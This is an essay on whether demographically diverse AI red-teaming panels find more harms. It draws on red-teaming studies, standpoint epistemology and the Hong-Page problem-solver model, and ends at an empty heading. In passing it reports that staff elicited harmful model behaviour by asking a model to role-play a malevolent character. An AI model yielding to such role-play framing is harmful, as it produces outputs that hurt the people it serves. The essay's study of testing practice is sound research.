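# Does the demographic diversity of evaluators change which harms AI testing finds?

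## What is the claim, and who tests AI systems?

Before releasing an AI system, developers usually ask people to try to make it misbehave, so they can find and reduce its faults. This practice is called red teaming, after military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. Developers, researchers and regulators often ask that the testers differ from one another in gender, ethnicity, age, nationality and similar attributes. Their reason is a factual claim, which could be wrong, that a group of similar people will overlook harms that others would notice.

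Text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written description, are a typical example. When asked for a blind person doing something ordinary, these models repeatedly show someone in a blindfold. Many sighted viewers would probably overlook this or think it a clumsy way to show blindness. People who know how blind people live see a demeaning stereotype, because blind people don't go about their daily lives in blindfolds. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) measured how common such harmful pictures are. They generated 1,200 images of blind and low-vision people and 1,200 of people with dwarfism, using descriptions that members of the two communities had written of how they wished to appear. Programs designed to flag harmful pictures classed every image as safe. Disability experts using guidelines for each community found a harm in 32.2% of the images of blind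 and low-vision people and 37.5% of those of people with dwarfism.

The experts were researchers with long ties to the two communities. Xu and colleagues relied on them to spare community members from seeing offensive pictures, though two advocacy organisations checked the guidelines. The study compared these informed people with software. No panel of ordinary sighted people rated the same images, so it is only a plausible guess that people with no connection to blindness would have let the blindfolds through.

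### The exact claim

Put exactly, the claim is this: with panel size, skill and instructions held fixed, a demographically mixed panel finds harms that a uniform panel misses. An evaluator is anyone who takes part in testing, and a panel is a set of evaluators who pool their findings. Coverage is the share of a system's existing harms that a panel finds. If H is the set of harms that the system has, and Fᵢ is the set that evaluator i finds, then

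coverage = |F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ| / |H|

A harm that ten evaluators find counts once. If a system has 100 harms and two evaluators each find 30 of them, their coverage is 30% if they find the same harms and 60% if their lists don't overlap. The hope is that the lists of a mixed panel's members will overlap less. At the extreme, a uniform panel has a blind spot, a kind of harm that every member is unlikely to notice, and adding more people like them will hardly help. But nobody knows how many harms a real system has. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) call the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded" in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, an early and unusually detailed account of red teaming at the AI company Anthropic. Researchers can therefore only compare the number and kinds of distinct harms that each panel reports.

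A comparison between groups of evaluators tests the claim well only if other things are held fixed. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) recruited students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India to red team text-to-image models. They compared the students' submissions with those from Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier crowdsourced challenge held online. Only 83 prompts (the descriptions that users type in) appeared in both collections. This small overlap is weaker support for the claim than it first appears, because the two projects differed in other ways. At least 524 students took part, compared with 104 people in the online challenge. The students also had workshops on AI safety, faculty supervisors, and regular feedback that urged them to draw on local life. Some of the difference may come from where the students live, and some from what their teachers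 told them to look for.

Two panels with the same make-up will also differ a little by chance, so the claim has to be about the average over many panels. Diversity may also help a panel find some kinds of harm while making it miss others. If half of an American panel were replaced with the same number of Ghanaians, it might find more violations of West African taboos but fewer harms that depend on American slang. That result would support the claim as stated even if coverage were no higher, though advocates of diverse testing usually want higher coverage too. A uniform panel can be drawn from any group, not just white or Western people, so a panel made up entirely of blind women is uniform and, if the claim is right, will also miss some harms.

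### Finding a harm and judging one

Harm discovery means finding a harmful behaviour that testers had not already listed. At the start of the Nigerian part of Rastogi and colleagues' project, some participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye, generated from a prompt in Pidgin, because cats are locally associated with witchcraft. The usual categories of image safety, such as violence, hate speech and sexual content, do not cover this.

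Harm judgement means deciding whether an existing output is harmful, and how seriously. Raters do this work. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations in which a red teamer had tried to make a language model behave badly, and rate how successful the attempt was. Agreement between the reviewers and the original red teamers about the same conversations was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reducing the five-point ratings to yes or no raised it to 0.49.

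A count of flags does not show whether panels differ in what they notice or in what they object to. If a uniform panel flags 80 outputs and a mixed panel flags 120, the extra 40 may be harms that nobody on the uniform panel noticed, or outputs that everybody noticed but some people minded more.

Evaluators can even find more harms without judging outputs more harshly. Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *I wouldn't say offensive but*, held 19 focus groups in which 56 people with disabilities asked a chatbot for stories, for instance about a disabled person doing their job. The participants rarely called the replies blatantly offensive or toxic, but they recognised stereotypes from their own lives, among them the able-bodied saviour and "inspiration porn", which presents disabled people as inspiring for doing ordinary things. A toxicity rating scale would have recorded little of this.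 The study had no group of non-disabled participants, so it cannot show that other people would have missed the stereotypes.

Diversity can be demographic or cognitive. Demographic diversity is variety in attributes such as gender, ethnicity, age, nationality, class or disability, so a panel of Californians becomes more diverse in this sense when a student from Kano joins it. Cognitive diversity is variety in knowledge, methods or ways of searching for problems, whatever people's demographics. For example, Ganguli and colleagues' 324 paid red teamers produced 38,961 attacks, but none used a type of attack that Anthropic staff found through informal experiments. The staff succeeded by asking the model to play a malevolent character. They presumably found this attack because of what they knew about the model, and there is no reason to think their age or ethnicity played a part.

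Demographics may be a rough guide to what people know, and standpoint theory, a family of philosophical views about how social position affects knowledge, offers reasons why. But the guide can fail, because people from different countries may still use similar methods. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. They lived in eight countries on three continents, but all had a background in computer science, 15 were doctoral students, and their methods varied very little. Twenty thought of red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, and 19 worked only with single prompts, not longer conversations.

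### Four stages of testing

The make-up of a panel could matter when people choose what to test, elicit bad behaviour, judge the outputs, or decide which findings to act on.

The people who design a test choose which categories of harm, languages and kinds of user it covers, and whatever they leave out will probably go unexamined. Their omissions can also spread, because many teams test with prompts that someone else collected. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, ten of whom reused existing collections.

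Red teamers try to elicit harmful outputs, and what they find is limited by what they think to try. Ganguli and colleagues let their red teamers choose their own topics and told them to be creative. None of the attacks concerned computer code, although the models had learned from code and could presumably have helped to write malicious programs. More specialists on the team might have closed that gap, but a different mix of ages or ethnicities probably would not have.

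Raters then judge what the red teamers have elicited. The same people can do both jobs, but the jobs require different abilities. A person might be no better than anyone else at provoking slurs against their own group but much better at recognising them, so evidence about raters is weak evidence about red teamers. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a red-teaming project at Google DeepMind, assigned the two jobs as separate tasks to compare in-group evaluators, who belong to the group that an output concerns, with out-group evaluators on each.

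A mixed panel can report possible harms, but managers and engineers who may never have sat on it usually decide which findings to act on. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it. They describe organisations that resist the findings or carry on as before, and subtle risks to vulnerable users that stay invisible until after release. Even a developer who is willing to act on a finding may not know how. Rastogi and colleagues collected images that participants regarded as bad omens, such as a monitor lizard inside a house, but leave open how a model should respond when someone asks for such an image.

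### Who has done the testing

*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) lists contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers, crowd workers and ordinary users as the people who red-team AI systems. It adds that non-disclosure agreements often hide their work, so what outsiders know about red teamers comes largely from the projects that chose to publish.

Anthropic's early project is still one of the fullest records of who tests AI systems. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Only 115 filled in the demographic survey. Of those, 60 were women, 54 were men and one was non-binary. Ninety-four were white, ten Black, three Asian and one Hispanic. Ninety-four were heterosexual, 106 reported no disability, and nobody was under 25. About two-thirds had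 a college degree, roughly double the national share. The white majority was only a little larger than in the national population, so on ethnicity the sample's small size seems a bigger problem than skew. One person reported difficulty seeing and one identified as Middle Eastern or North African, and a single person could hardly represent either group, even if the percentages matched the population.

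These figures also count workers rather than attacks, and some 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Those 50 may or may not be among the 115 who answered the survey. Because the data was anonymous, Ganguli and colleagues could not examine whether the red teamers' demographics affected the kind of attacks they made or how well the attacks worked. Weidinger and colleagues nevertheless cite the study to support their claim that a lack of demographic diversity can aggravate blind spots, since attacks often reflect the attackers' own limited experience. The hypothesis is reasonable, but Ganguli's team could not test it. The survey fits Weidinger and colleagues' description of earlier red teams as mostly white, heterosexual and without disabilities, but not their statement that these teams often had more men than women.

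There is little evidence on how often teams report their raters' demographics. Weidinger and colleagues say in a footnote that very few red-teaming reports describe their raters, but they give no count. They suspect that teams that made no deliberate effort to recruit widely are less diverse than those that published figures. That seems likely, since a team that had made the effort would want to mention it.

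More recent projects are skewed in other ways. An estimated 57% of the participants in Adversarial Nibbler came from North America, 20% from Asia, 13% from Europe and 7% from Latin America, which leaves about 3% for Africa and everywhere else. Rastogi and colleagues tried to correct this by working in smaller cities such as Mangalore and Cape Coast. However, their participants were all university students, so they were younger, better educated and probably more exposed to Western media than their neighbours. The 17 practitioners Ren and colleagues interviewed had an average age of 26, and two were women. Few of these people work for the companies whose models are most widely used. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues traced the origins of 107 red-teaming datasets and code repositories and found that 39 came from universities alone, 34 from universities and companies together, 19 from companies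 alone and 15 from open-source communities. They invited 16 industry practitioners to interviews, and three accepted.

The documented red teams have generally been educated, fairly young, often American and mostly without disabilities. These demographics alone cannot establish whether the teams missed many harms as a result.

### Knowledge, fairness and legitimacy

So far the argument for mixed panels has been that they find more harms, or different ones. Many advocates also have two other reasons in mind, which they do not always keep separate. Weidinger and colleagues, for example, want red teaming to yield data that is "legitimate and reliable". A reliable rating tends to be correct, while a legitimate one comes from somebody with the standing to give it.

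One of these other reasons is fairness to the people whom a system affects. Even if sighted experts and blind people flagged exactly the same pictures, there would be something wrong with deciding how a model may portray blind people without asking any of them, because they have to live with the result. But putting affected people on the panel is not always fair, because the work can hurt them. The project in Punjab paid for access to a counsellor, and roughly 39% of the students used it. Because of the same concern, experts rather than community members labelled the images of blind people and people with dwarfism.

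The other reason is public legitimacy, meaning whether the public has good grounds to accept the outcome of testing. Many people would object to being tried by a panel of retired judges instead of twelve citizens drawn by lot, even if the judges' verdicts were just as accurate. Similarly, the people who will use an AI system may reasonably refuse to let a few dozen engineers decide for them what counts as harmful, even if the engineers overlook nothing.

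A developer's reason for using a mixed panel matters in practice. If a written guideline or a better detector came to find every harm that a mixed panel finds, a developer who cared only about knowledge could drop the panel, but one who cared about fairness or legitimacy would have no reason to. A developer may be right to recruit a mixed panel because affected people deserve a say, but that doesn't justify claiming that its tests now miss fewer harms.

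## Why might social position reveal harms that others miss?

Standpoint theory is the best-known philosophical account of how a person's place in society affects what they know. It grew out of feminist philosophy and sociology in the 1970s and 1980s, and its founders wrote about housework, factories and university departments. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, doubts that any of its advocates ever held that oppressed people automatically know best, though critics often read the theory that way.

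The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* illustrates the basic idea with an example from the philosopher Terri Elliot. Two people approach the same building. One sees an entrance, while the other, who uses a wheelchair, sees stairs and no ramp. Both are right about what they see, but only the wheelchair user has noticed that the building shuts some people out.

### Three claims about position and knowledge

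The theory combines three claims. The most modest is that what people know depends partly on their social position. Wylie explains that people's place in a system of power affects their material circumstances, the work they do, the people they deal with and the concepts they have to make sense of their experience. This applies to everyone. A landlord and a tenant, for example, each know things about eviction that the other doesn't.

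A more contentious claim is that some marginalised positions, those with little social or economic power, give an advantage on some questions. Wylie calls this the inversion thesis, because it reverses the usual assumption that educated and comfortable people are better informed. Nancy Hartsock, a political philosopher, adapted the idea from Marxism. Marxists thought that workers were better placed than owners to understand capitalism, because workers did the labour that kept it going and had a motive to find out what was wrong with it. Hartsock argued similarly about women, who bore children and did most of the work of raising them. In 1983 she wrote that under domination "the vision available to the rulers will be both partial and perverse". *The self-undermining of feminist standpoint theory* (2025), a post on the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, treats this passage as the core of the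 theory. Tanesini, in *Standpoint Then and Now*, adds that powerful people often have selfish reasons not to know how others live.

In *Learning from the outsider within*, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins gave another reason. She described Black women as "outsiders within", people who work inside an institution without fully belonging to it. A Black servant in a white household has to learn how her employers think, while they can get by knowing almost nothing about her life, so she has two views of the world to compare. Wylie illustrates this with Blanche, the heroine of a detective novel by Barbara Neely, who takes a temporary job as a domestic servant and uncovers a murder in the family she works for. The family talk in front of Blanche as if she weren't there. She also cleans up their messes, takes out their rubbish, and checks her guesses with friends who know other servants. The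 novel shows how servants could know more, though it isn't evidence that they do.

The remaining claim is that research, especially research on power, should start from the lives of marginalised people. Sandra Harding, a philosopher of science, thought this would give a less distorted picture of men's lives as well as women's. Researchers who start from someone's life take their questions from it, but they don't have to accept that person's answers. For example, feminists asked why violence against women was so common and why people so often blamed the victims. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits them with helping to prompt wider research into family violence, including violence against children, elderly people and male partners. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) thought successes like this needed explaining, since openly political researchers had found sexist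 bias in biology and social science that supposedly neutral researchers had missed.

These claims have different consequences for choosing a panel. If knowledge merely depends on position, rich and poor people both have blind spots, and the panel should include a mix of people. If marginalised people have an advantage on certain questions, they should make up more of the panel for those questions. The advice about starting points applies mainly to the people who decide what to test.

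Intemann (2010), in *25 Years of Feminist Empiricism and Standpoint Theory*, compares standpoint theory with feminist empiricism, whose best-known advocate, Helen Longino, holds that criticism from different points of view makes science more objective. Intemann finds that the two schools now agree on much but still differ over which kind of diversity helps. Roughly, the empiricists want a variety of values and interests, while the standpoint theorists want a variety of social positions. The standpoint theorists' view therefore supports demographic diversity more directly.

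### Why membership is not enough

Standpoint theorists deny that knowledge comes automatically with membership of a group, so recruiting one member may not remove a developer's blind spot. They distinguish a social position, which a person occupies, from a standpoint, which people achieve by thinking critically about their position, usually together and as part of a political struggle. This is partly why Hartsock spoke of a "feminist" standpoint rather than a women's one. People from outside the group can also achieve the standpoint, as Marx did without being a factory worker, though Tanesini thinks members of dominant groups face greater obstacles.

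Reflection matters because people can misread their own experience. Collins pointed out that Black women also absorb stereotypes about themselves, such as the "Mammy", a Black servant devoted to the white family she serves. They may then blame themselves for what an unjust society does to them. Similarly, a woman who is repeatedly passed over for promotion may conclude that she isn't good enough. If she compares her experience with her colleagues', she may find a pattern that nobody could have seen in a single career. In *What Knowers Know Well*, Wylie (2011) uses a real case of this kind, a 1999 report on discrimination against women in the School of Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to distinguish what people know because of their social position from what they learn by thinking critically about how an institution produces knowledge.

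It isn't clear how much people need to reflect on their social position before it helps them notice what others miss. Women did most of the early archaeological research on gender, yet according to Wylie's 2003 paper, nearly half of those who attended the first "Archaeology of Gender" conference, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism. They belonged to the first generations of archaeologists that were more than 20% women. Wylie thinks that being a woman in such a masculine discipline was enough to make some of them notice neglected questions. But people who go to a conference on gender are self-selected, so the case is weak evidence of what an average woman archaeologist would have noticed.

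Rastogi and colleagues' student red teamers had both local knowledge and training in how to use it, so the same uncertainty applies to them. A standpoint theorist would expect the two to work together, but only a comparison with outsiders who had the same training could show that location contributed anything.

### The argument in four premises

The case for mixed panels can do without much of this theory. It rests on morally relevant facts, which are facts on which the wrongness or seriousness of an outcome depends, for example that people use a certain phrase as a slur. The argument has four premises:

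1. People's social position affects what they experience.
2. Some of these experiences give them access to morally relevant facts.
3. People who lack the experiences can't easily get access to those facts in other ways.
4. A panel member who has access to such a fact will notice when it matters, and will report it.

If all four are true, a panel that includes people from the relevant positions will tend to find harms that other panels miss.

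The history of the term "sexual harassment" is a good test of these premises. The philosopher Miranda Fricker tells it in her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), drawing on a memoir by the journalist Susan Brownmiller. Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University, where a senior professor kept touching her and once forced kisses on her in a lift. She took the stairs to avoid him, asked for a transfer, and left when she didn't get one. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left, and she didn't know how to describe what had happened, so she said her reasons were personal. The office turned her down. She later met other women at the university, and they discovered that they had all had similar experiences and told nobody. While planning a public meeting about it, they tried out several names before someone suggested "harassment". *Standpoint Matters* (Wylie, 2012)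 takes up Fricker's diagnosis that people's shared vocabulary had a gap "where the name of a distinctive social experience should be".

Premise 1 clearly holds here. Junior office jobs went mostly to women and senior posts mostly to men, so this kind of treatment fell mainly on women. Not all women experienced it, and some men did, but the premise requires only an average difference.

Premise 2 is partly true. Wood knew that the professor's attentions were unwelcome, that they continued, and that she had given up her job because of them. The seriousness of what he did depends on these facts, and a colleague who saw him lean over her desk might have thought he was just being friendly. But she couldn't know from her own experience how common such treatment was, and learned that from the other women.

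Premise 3 was true at the time. Much of the harassment happened out of sight, the women kept quiet about it, and the men responsible had no reason to ask. Fricker argues in an earlier paper, *Epistemic Oppression and Epistemic Privilege*, that the powerful have an unfair advantage in shaping how everyone understands the social world. A word like "flirting" suited the professor much better than it suited Wood. The premise is less true of sexual harassment now, because the women's work gave everybody the concept. A man who has never experienced harassment can learn to recognise ordinary cases from a workplace policy. Similarly, the disability experts in Xu and colleagues' study could use written guidelines to spot demeaning pictures of blind people. Mixed panels should therefore help most with harms that nobody has yet written down.

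Premise 4 is the weakest. Wood had the relevant experience and an official asked her directly, but she still didn't report it. A tester might stay silent for similar reasons. She may have no word for what bothers her, the form may offer only "violence", "hate speech" and "sexual content", or she may be the only woman on the panel and not want to object alone. The women at Cornell found a word for their experience by talking to one another in an all-women group of students and staff. Their success is a reason to have women look for harms, but not a reason to place just one on each panel.

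The wheelchair user at the steps has the opposite problem. She has a word for what is missing and can easily report it, so premise 4 holds. But because the word exists, any inspector with a checklist can also find the fault, which weakens premise 3. A familiar name makes a harm easier to report, but also easier for outsiders to learn about. The argument is strongest when a fact is common knowledge within a group but almost unknown outside it. The Nigerian students who flagged the cat's eye knew such a fact. They could report it without special insight, and a tester in California would probably never have thought to ask about it.

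### Facts and opinions

Noticing a morally relevant fact is different from holding a moral opinion. Suppose two members of a committee hear Wood's case and see nothing wrong. One of them didn't know that she had asked for a transfer to get away from the professor, and he changes his mind when he finds out. The other already knew all the facts and thinks the professor was merely rude, so more information won't settle the disagreement with him.

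The argument for mixed panels relies on what people know, and doesn't assume that women, blind people or the poor have better moral judgement than anyone else. A committee could learn from Wood even if its members disagreed with her about most moral questions. They could also check what she told them, for instance by asking whether other women had had similar experiences with the same man. If she had said only that his behaviour was disgusting, they would have had nothing to check. Similarly, anyone can find out by asking around whether people in a Nigerian town associate cats with witchcraft. Whether an image model should avoid such pictures is a matter of opinion, and the students might well have disagreed about it.

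Keeping to facts also helps answer an objection known as the bias paradox. Longino and another philosopher, Susan Hekman, saw a tension between standpoint theory's claims that all knowledge comes from some social position and that some positions are better than others. If the first claim is true, nobody has a neutral place from which to judge the second. Wylie replies that we can compare positions one inquiry at a time, using ordinary standards such as fit with the evidence, consistency and explanatory power. Blanche is a better detective than the police in the novel because she has more evidence and has tested more explanations against it. This reply is convincing where the advantage concerns facts, but it would be much less convincing for moral opinions, since people don't agree on how to test those.

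People's values affect which facts they consider relevant. Someone who thinks that mockery does no harm won't care that a picture mocks blind people. According to Tanesini, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that values may properly influence which truths are worth looking for, but only the evidence should decide what is true. A panel can likewise use its members' values to choose what to look for and then check whether it is there.

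Some morally relevant facts are about people's opinions. For example, a survey could establish that most members of a group find a word degrading. One panel member's dislike of the word is only weak evidence that most of the group shares it.

### Differences within groups

People in the same demographic group can have different experiences. Tanesini accepts the argument of Elizabeth Spelman and bell hooks that no experience is common to all women, because a woman can't separate what comes from her gender from what comes from her race or sexuality. She adds that even the weaker claim, that most women share some significant beliefs or experiences because of their position, appears to be false. Collins and others responded by describing many standpoints, such as a Black feminist one, instead of one for all women. Recognizing many standpoints is more accurate but makes it harder to recruit evaluators.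 Five attributes with two values each produce 32 combinations, more than most panels could include.

The argument for mixed panels requires only that members of a group are more likely than outsiders to know a relevant fact, not that all of them know it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30% of the group know it and 5% of outsiders do. A single evaluator from the group probably won't know it, so a token member does little good. If a developer picks three members at random, the chance that at least one knows it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, compared with 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, for three outsiders. If 25% of outsiders knew the fact, their figure would be 58%, and the group's advantage would shrink to about 8 percentage points. The size of the gap between the group and outsiders therefore matters more than whether everyone in the group agrees.

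A related objection is that any advantage comes from particular experiences or motives, not from oppression itself. The philosopher Lidal Dror argues that oppressed people tend to know more about the systems that oppress them because they tend to have more of the relevant experiences and more reason to pay attention. Dror holds that other people could in principle gain the same knowledge, except possibly knowledge of what oppression feels like. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, have since asked whether oppressed people might also have an emotional advantage.

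The Love of All Wisdom blog post *Being marginalized doesn't make you smarter* (2026) accepts that white male sociologists had missed important parts of social life because they hadn't experienced them. But it argues that Black women's insights were especially valuable because sociology had left them out, not because society had marginalised them. On this view, what a new evaluator adds depends on who is already on the panel, so a rich man might add something to a panel of poor women.

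I think these objections succeed against the stronger versions of standpoint theory but barely affect the four premises, since premise 2 is about experiences rather than oppression as such. The objections do change whom to recruit. If the useful thing is experience of living with a blind person, a blind man's sister may have more of it than someone who lost his sight last month. If motive is part of the advantage, a developer can supply some of that motive by paying testers well. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a reply to Dror, points out that social position can still serve as a proxy for advantages that nobody can observe directly. That is a sensible reason to use demographics when a recruiter knows nothing else about the candidates, but a poor one when the recruiter could ask what they have done and seen.

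Oppression can also hide facts from the people who suffer it. Uma Narayan, whose work Wylie discusses, observed that oppression often keeps people from education, so they may know every detail of their treatment without knowing what causes it. Wylie gives the example of factory workers on the Mexican border who know exactly how managers squeeze more work out of them, but may not know why a company moved the factory there from West Virginia. Other people learn to hide what they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes professional women who suppress part of themselves at work to fit in, and a tester who wants to keep her contract might do the same.

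Wylie argues that any advantage is limited to certain questions, and that only research can establish which ones. This is reasonable, but it means a developer can't use the theory to predict where a marginalised tester will do better. Wylie's view also suggests that testers with first-hand experience will often need to work with people who have technical knowledge.

### Who reaches the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but thinks people often apply them badly. *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* begins with a phone conversation between Táíwò and a journalist called Helen, who had decided not to write a story because she didn't know what it was like to be Black. She offered him her notes. Táíwò is Black, but he was a professor and hadn't grown up in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood she had in mind. If he had grown up in one, he writes, they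 probably wouldn't have been on the phone.

He argues that the process that brings people into a room also makes them unlike those they are supposed to represent. His parents could settle in the United States because its immigration law favoured skilled workers, and their advantages helped him get into good classes and then university. He contrasts the about 112,000 Nigerian Americans who have advanced degrees with the 82 million Nigerians who live on less than a dollar a day. Recruitment for AI testing can select people in a similar way, as when Rastogi and colleagues recruited through universities.

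Táíwò also objects to deference, the habit of accepting what someone says because of the group they belong to. He concedes it is often an improvement on what came before, and that the person deferred to may well know more than anyone else present. But it can favour the most advantaged members of a group, and it lets everyone else avoid responsibility for working out the truth. He does not think suffering reliably teaches people anything, either.

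He prefers the example of Flint, Michigan, which changed its water supply in April 2014. Within a month, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled alarming. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe and later produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. Residents handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and found scientists with laboratories, whose help let them prove that the water contained dangerous amounts of lead. They did this without asking anyone to defer to them. The emergency manager who oversaw the change was African American, like many of the people it poisoned, but this shared identity hadn't protected them.

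The argument for mixed panels doesn't depend on deference either. It requires a panel member to report a fact, which others can then investigate. Táíwò's point about selection is more damaging to the argument. If the people who reach the panel lack the experiences for which the developer recruited them, premise 2 fails for that panel, however diverse its demographics. The developer may even be worse off than with a uniform panel, because its team will stop looking for the harms it thinks the panel has covered.

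## Can a mixed panel find more than its best members?

Even if a developer recruits testers who know different things, the panel may find fewer harms than one made up of the most skilled testers. Philosophers and modellers have tried to work out when variety in a group makes up for a lack of individual skill. They mostly had scientists or simulated problem solvers in mind, so their results need some adapting before they apply to AI testers.

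### Criticism from people with other assumptions

The feminist empiricist Helen Longino points out that evidence doesn't show by itself what it is evidence for, so scientists rely on background assumptions to connect it to hypotheses. An assumption that everyone in a field shares can go unnoticed because nobody has a reason to mention it. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she discusses the chipped stones that early humans left behind. Anthropologists who assumed that men's hunting had driven human evolution took the stones for hunting tools. Others, who thought women's gathering had mattered more, pointed out that people could have used the same stones to prepare plants. It took people who didn't share the first group's assumption to expose it, because closer study of the stones could not have done so. Similarly, a red team whose members all assume that users write standard English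 will probably never test the model in Pidgin.

Longino thinks that criticism makes a community's conclusions more objective only under four conditions:

1. The community has recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
2. Its members share some standards that critics can appeal to.
3. The community responds to criticism and changes its views over time. Longino calls this uptake.
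4. Qualified members have equal intellectual authority, so a view can't prevail just because powerful people hold it.

Recruiting different people doesn't by itself meet any of these conditions. A tester may notice something her colleagues missed but have nowhere to report it, or she may report it to an organisation that doesn't act on it, like some that Ren and colleagues describe.

The need for shared standards also limits how varied a group can usefully be. *The epistemic significance of diversity* (2019) argues that scientific communities have to balance cognitive diversity against this need. If two testers can't agree on what would show that a model had misbehaved, they will have trouble correcting each other.

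Longino explains why criticism from outsiders could help, but not how much it helps or when it is worth giving up some skill to get it. In *Accounting for the Epistemic Benefits of Diversity*, Harron supports the view that socially diverse research communities are better at criticism, but finds that the usual arguments don't explain in enough detail how the benefit arises. Building a formal model at least requires spelling out every step.

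### The Hong-Page model

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, describe conditions under which a randomly chosen group solves a hard problem better than a group chosen for high test scores. They imagine an organisation that tests a thousand applicants, who score between 60% and 90%, and can hire either 20 of the top scorers or 20 applicants at random.

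In the main simulation, the problem is a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each point represents a possible solution, such as an engine design, and its value represents how good that solution is. A problem solver is a simple program defined by three different whole-number step lengths from 1 to 12, in a fixed order, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible programs.

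For example, the problem solver (1, 4, 11) might start at point 100, which has a value of 60. It first checks point 101, one step ahead. The value there is 45, so it stays put and checks point 104, four steps ahead. The value there is 72, so it moves to point 104 and then checks point 115, eleven steps ahead. It keeps cycling through its three steps until none of them leads to a higher value. If points 105, 108 and 115 all have values below 72, it stops at point 104, even though there may be much better points elsewhere. Its ability is the average value of the points where it stops, across all 2,000 possible starting points.

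One member of a team searches until it gets stuck, the next starts from there, and they take turns until nobody can find an improvement. The team therefore gets stuck only where every member would get stuck.

Hong and Page compared a team of the ten problem solvers with the highest individual scores with a team of ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, the top scorers averaged 92.56 and the random team 94.53. When Hong and Page allowed step lengths of up to 20, the averages were 93.52 and 96.08. With teams of twenty and step lengths of up to 12, they were 93.78 and 94.72. The gap was smaller because a larger team of top scorers is more varied.

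The top scorers do worse as a team because they are so alike that when one gets stuck, the others have little new to try. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation with teams of nine on 1,000 random circles. The random team did better than the team of top scorers on 97.6% of them. On one circle, all nine top scorers used the step lengths 4 and 12.

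The random team's members were also almost as able individually as the best problem solvers. In one typical run, the best of all 1,320 problem solvers averaged 87.3 alone and the worst averaged 84.3. AI testers may differ far more than this. If a few skilled red teamers find ten times as many harms as the average applicant, replacing them with random applicants would be much riskier than choosing the random team was in Hong and Page's simulation.

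Hong and Page's model covers only cognitive diversity, which they call functional diversity. Its problem solvers search in different ways but have no gender, age or nationality. Hong and Page think it plausible that identity and experience influence how people approach problems. But they also warn that groups of people with different identities often have more conflict and less trust, neither of which is in the model. Using their result to argue for demographic diversity therefore requires separate evidence that the demographic groups in question search differently.

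### The theorem and its conditions

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they offered as an explanation of the simulation. Let V(x) be the value of a solution x, let x\* be the best solution, and let φ(x) be the point where a problem solver φ stops if it starts at x. The theorem has these conditions:

- A problem solver never ends up with a worse solution than it started with, and gains nothing by searching again from where it stopped. In symbols, V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) and φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
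- The problem is difficult. For every φ there is some starting point x from which it fails to reach x\*.
- The problem solvers are diverse. For every solution x other than x\*, there is some φ that moves away from it, so that φ(x) ≠ x.
- One problem solver has a higher average score than all the others.

The pool of problem solvers is finite, and random draws from it may pick the same one repeatedly. If the conditions hold, then with probability one there are two numbers, N₁ and a larger N, such that N₁ randomly drawn problem solvers do better together than the best N₁ out of N randomly drawn ones.

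The theorem is disputed, though it appears to give strong support for hiring at random. Page wrote in a 2007 book that the claim was as true as 1 + 1 = 2. Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected.

She explains its proof with a die. Suppose there are six problem solvers, one for each face, and number 1 is the best. If you throw the die fifty times and make a team from the results, the chance that it contains all six is better than 99.9%. If you instead throw the die 10,000 times and choose the best fifty results, number 1 will have come up about 1,667 times, so this team will be fifty copies of number 1. The copies all get stuck in the same places, so they do no better than a single copy, which sometimes fails. The random team does better because whenever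 one of its six different problem solvers gets stuck, another can carry on, so together they always reach the best solution.

The theorem therefore amounts to the claim that the best problem solver plus five others will beat the best problem solver alone. An employer can't use it to choose among applicants, because it requires a team larger than the number of different people available, and because people aren't copies of one another. Thompson points out that ten copies of a house-painting program would all paint the same wall, but ten human painters would divide up the work.

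The error she found is easier to repair. Problem solvers can satisfy the diversity condition by moving back and forth between two equally good solutions without reaching the best one. Her counterexample has four solutions, worth 1, 2, 2 and 3, and three problem solvers that can't get from either solution worth 2 to the one worth 3. The theorem holds if no two solutions have the same value. Grim and colleagues point out that Page's 2007 book had already added an assumption that fixes this.

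Thompson's criticism of the link between the theorem and the simulation is more serious. The theorem's diversity condition almost always fails in the simulation. A problem solver at the second-best point can improve only by landing on the best point, and because steps are at most 20 points long, the best point must be among the next 20. On a circle of 2,000 points, the chance of that is about 1%. In all other cases, any team that reaches the second-best point gets stuck there, so the theorem can't explain why the random team does better.

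### Randomness or coverage?

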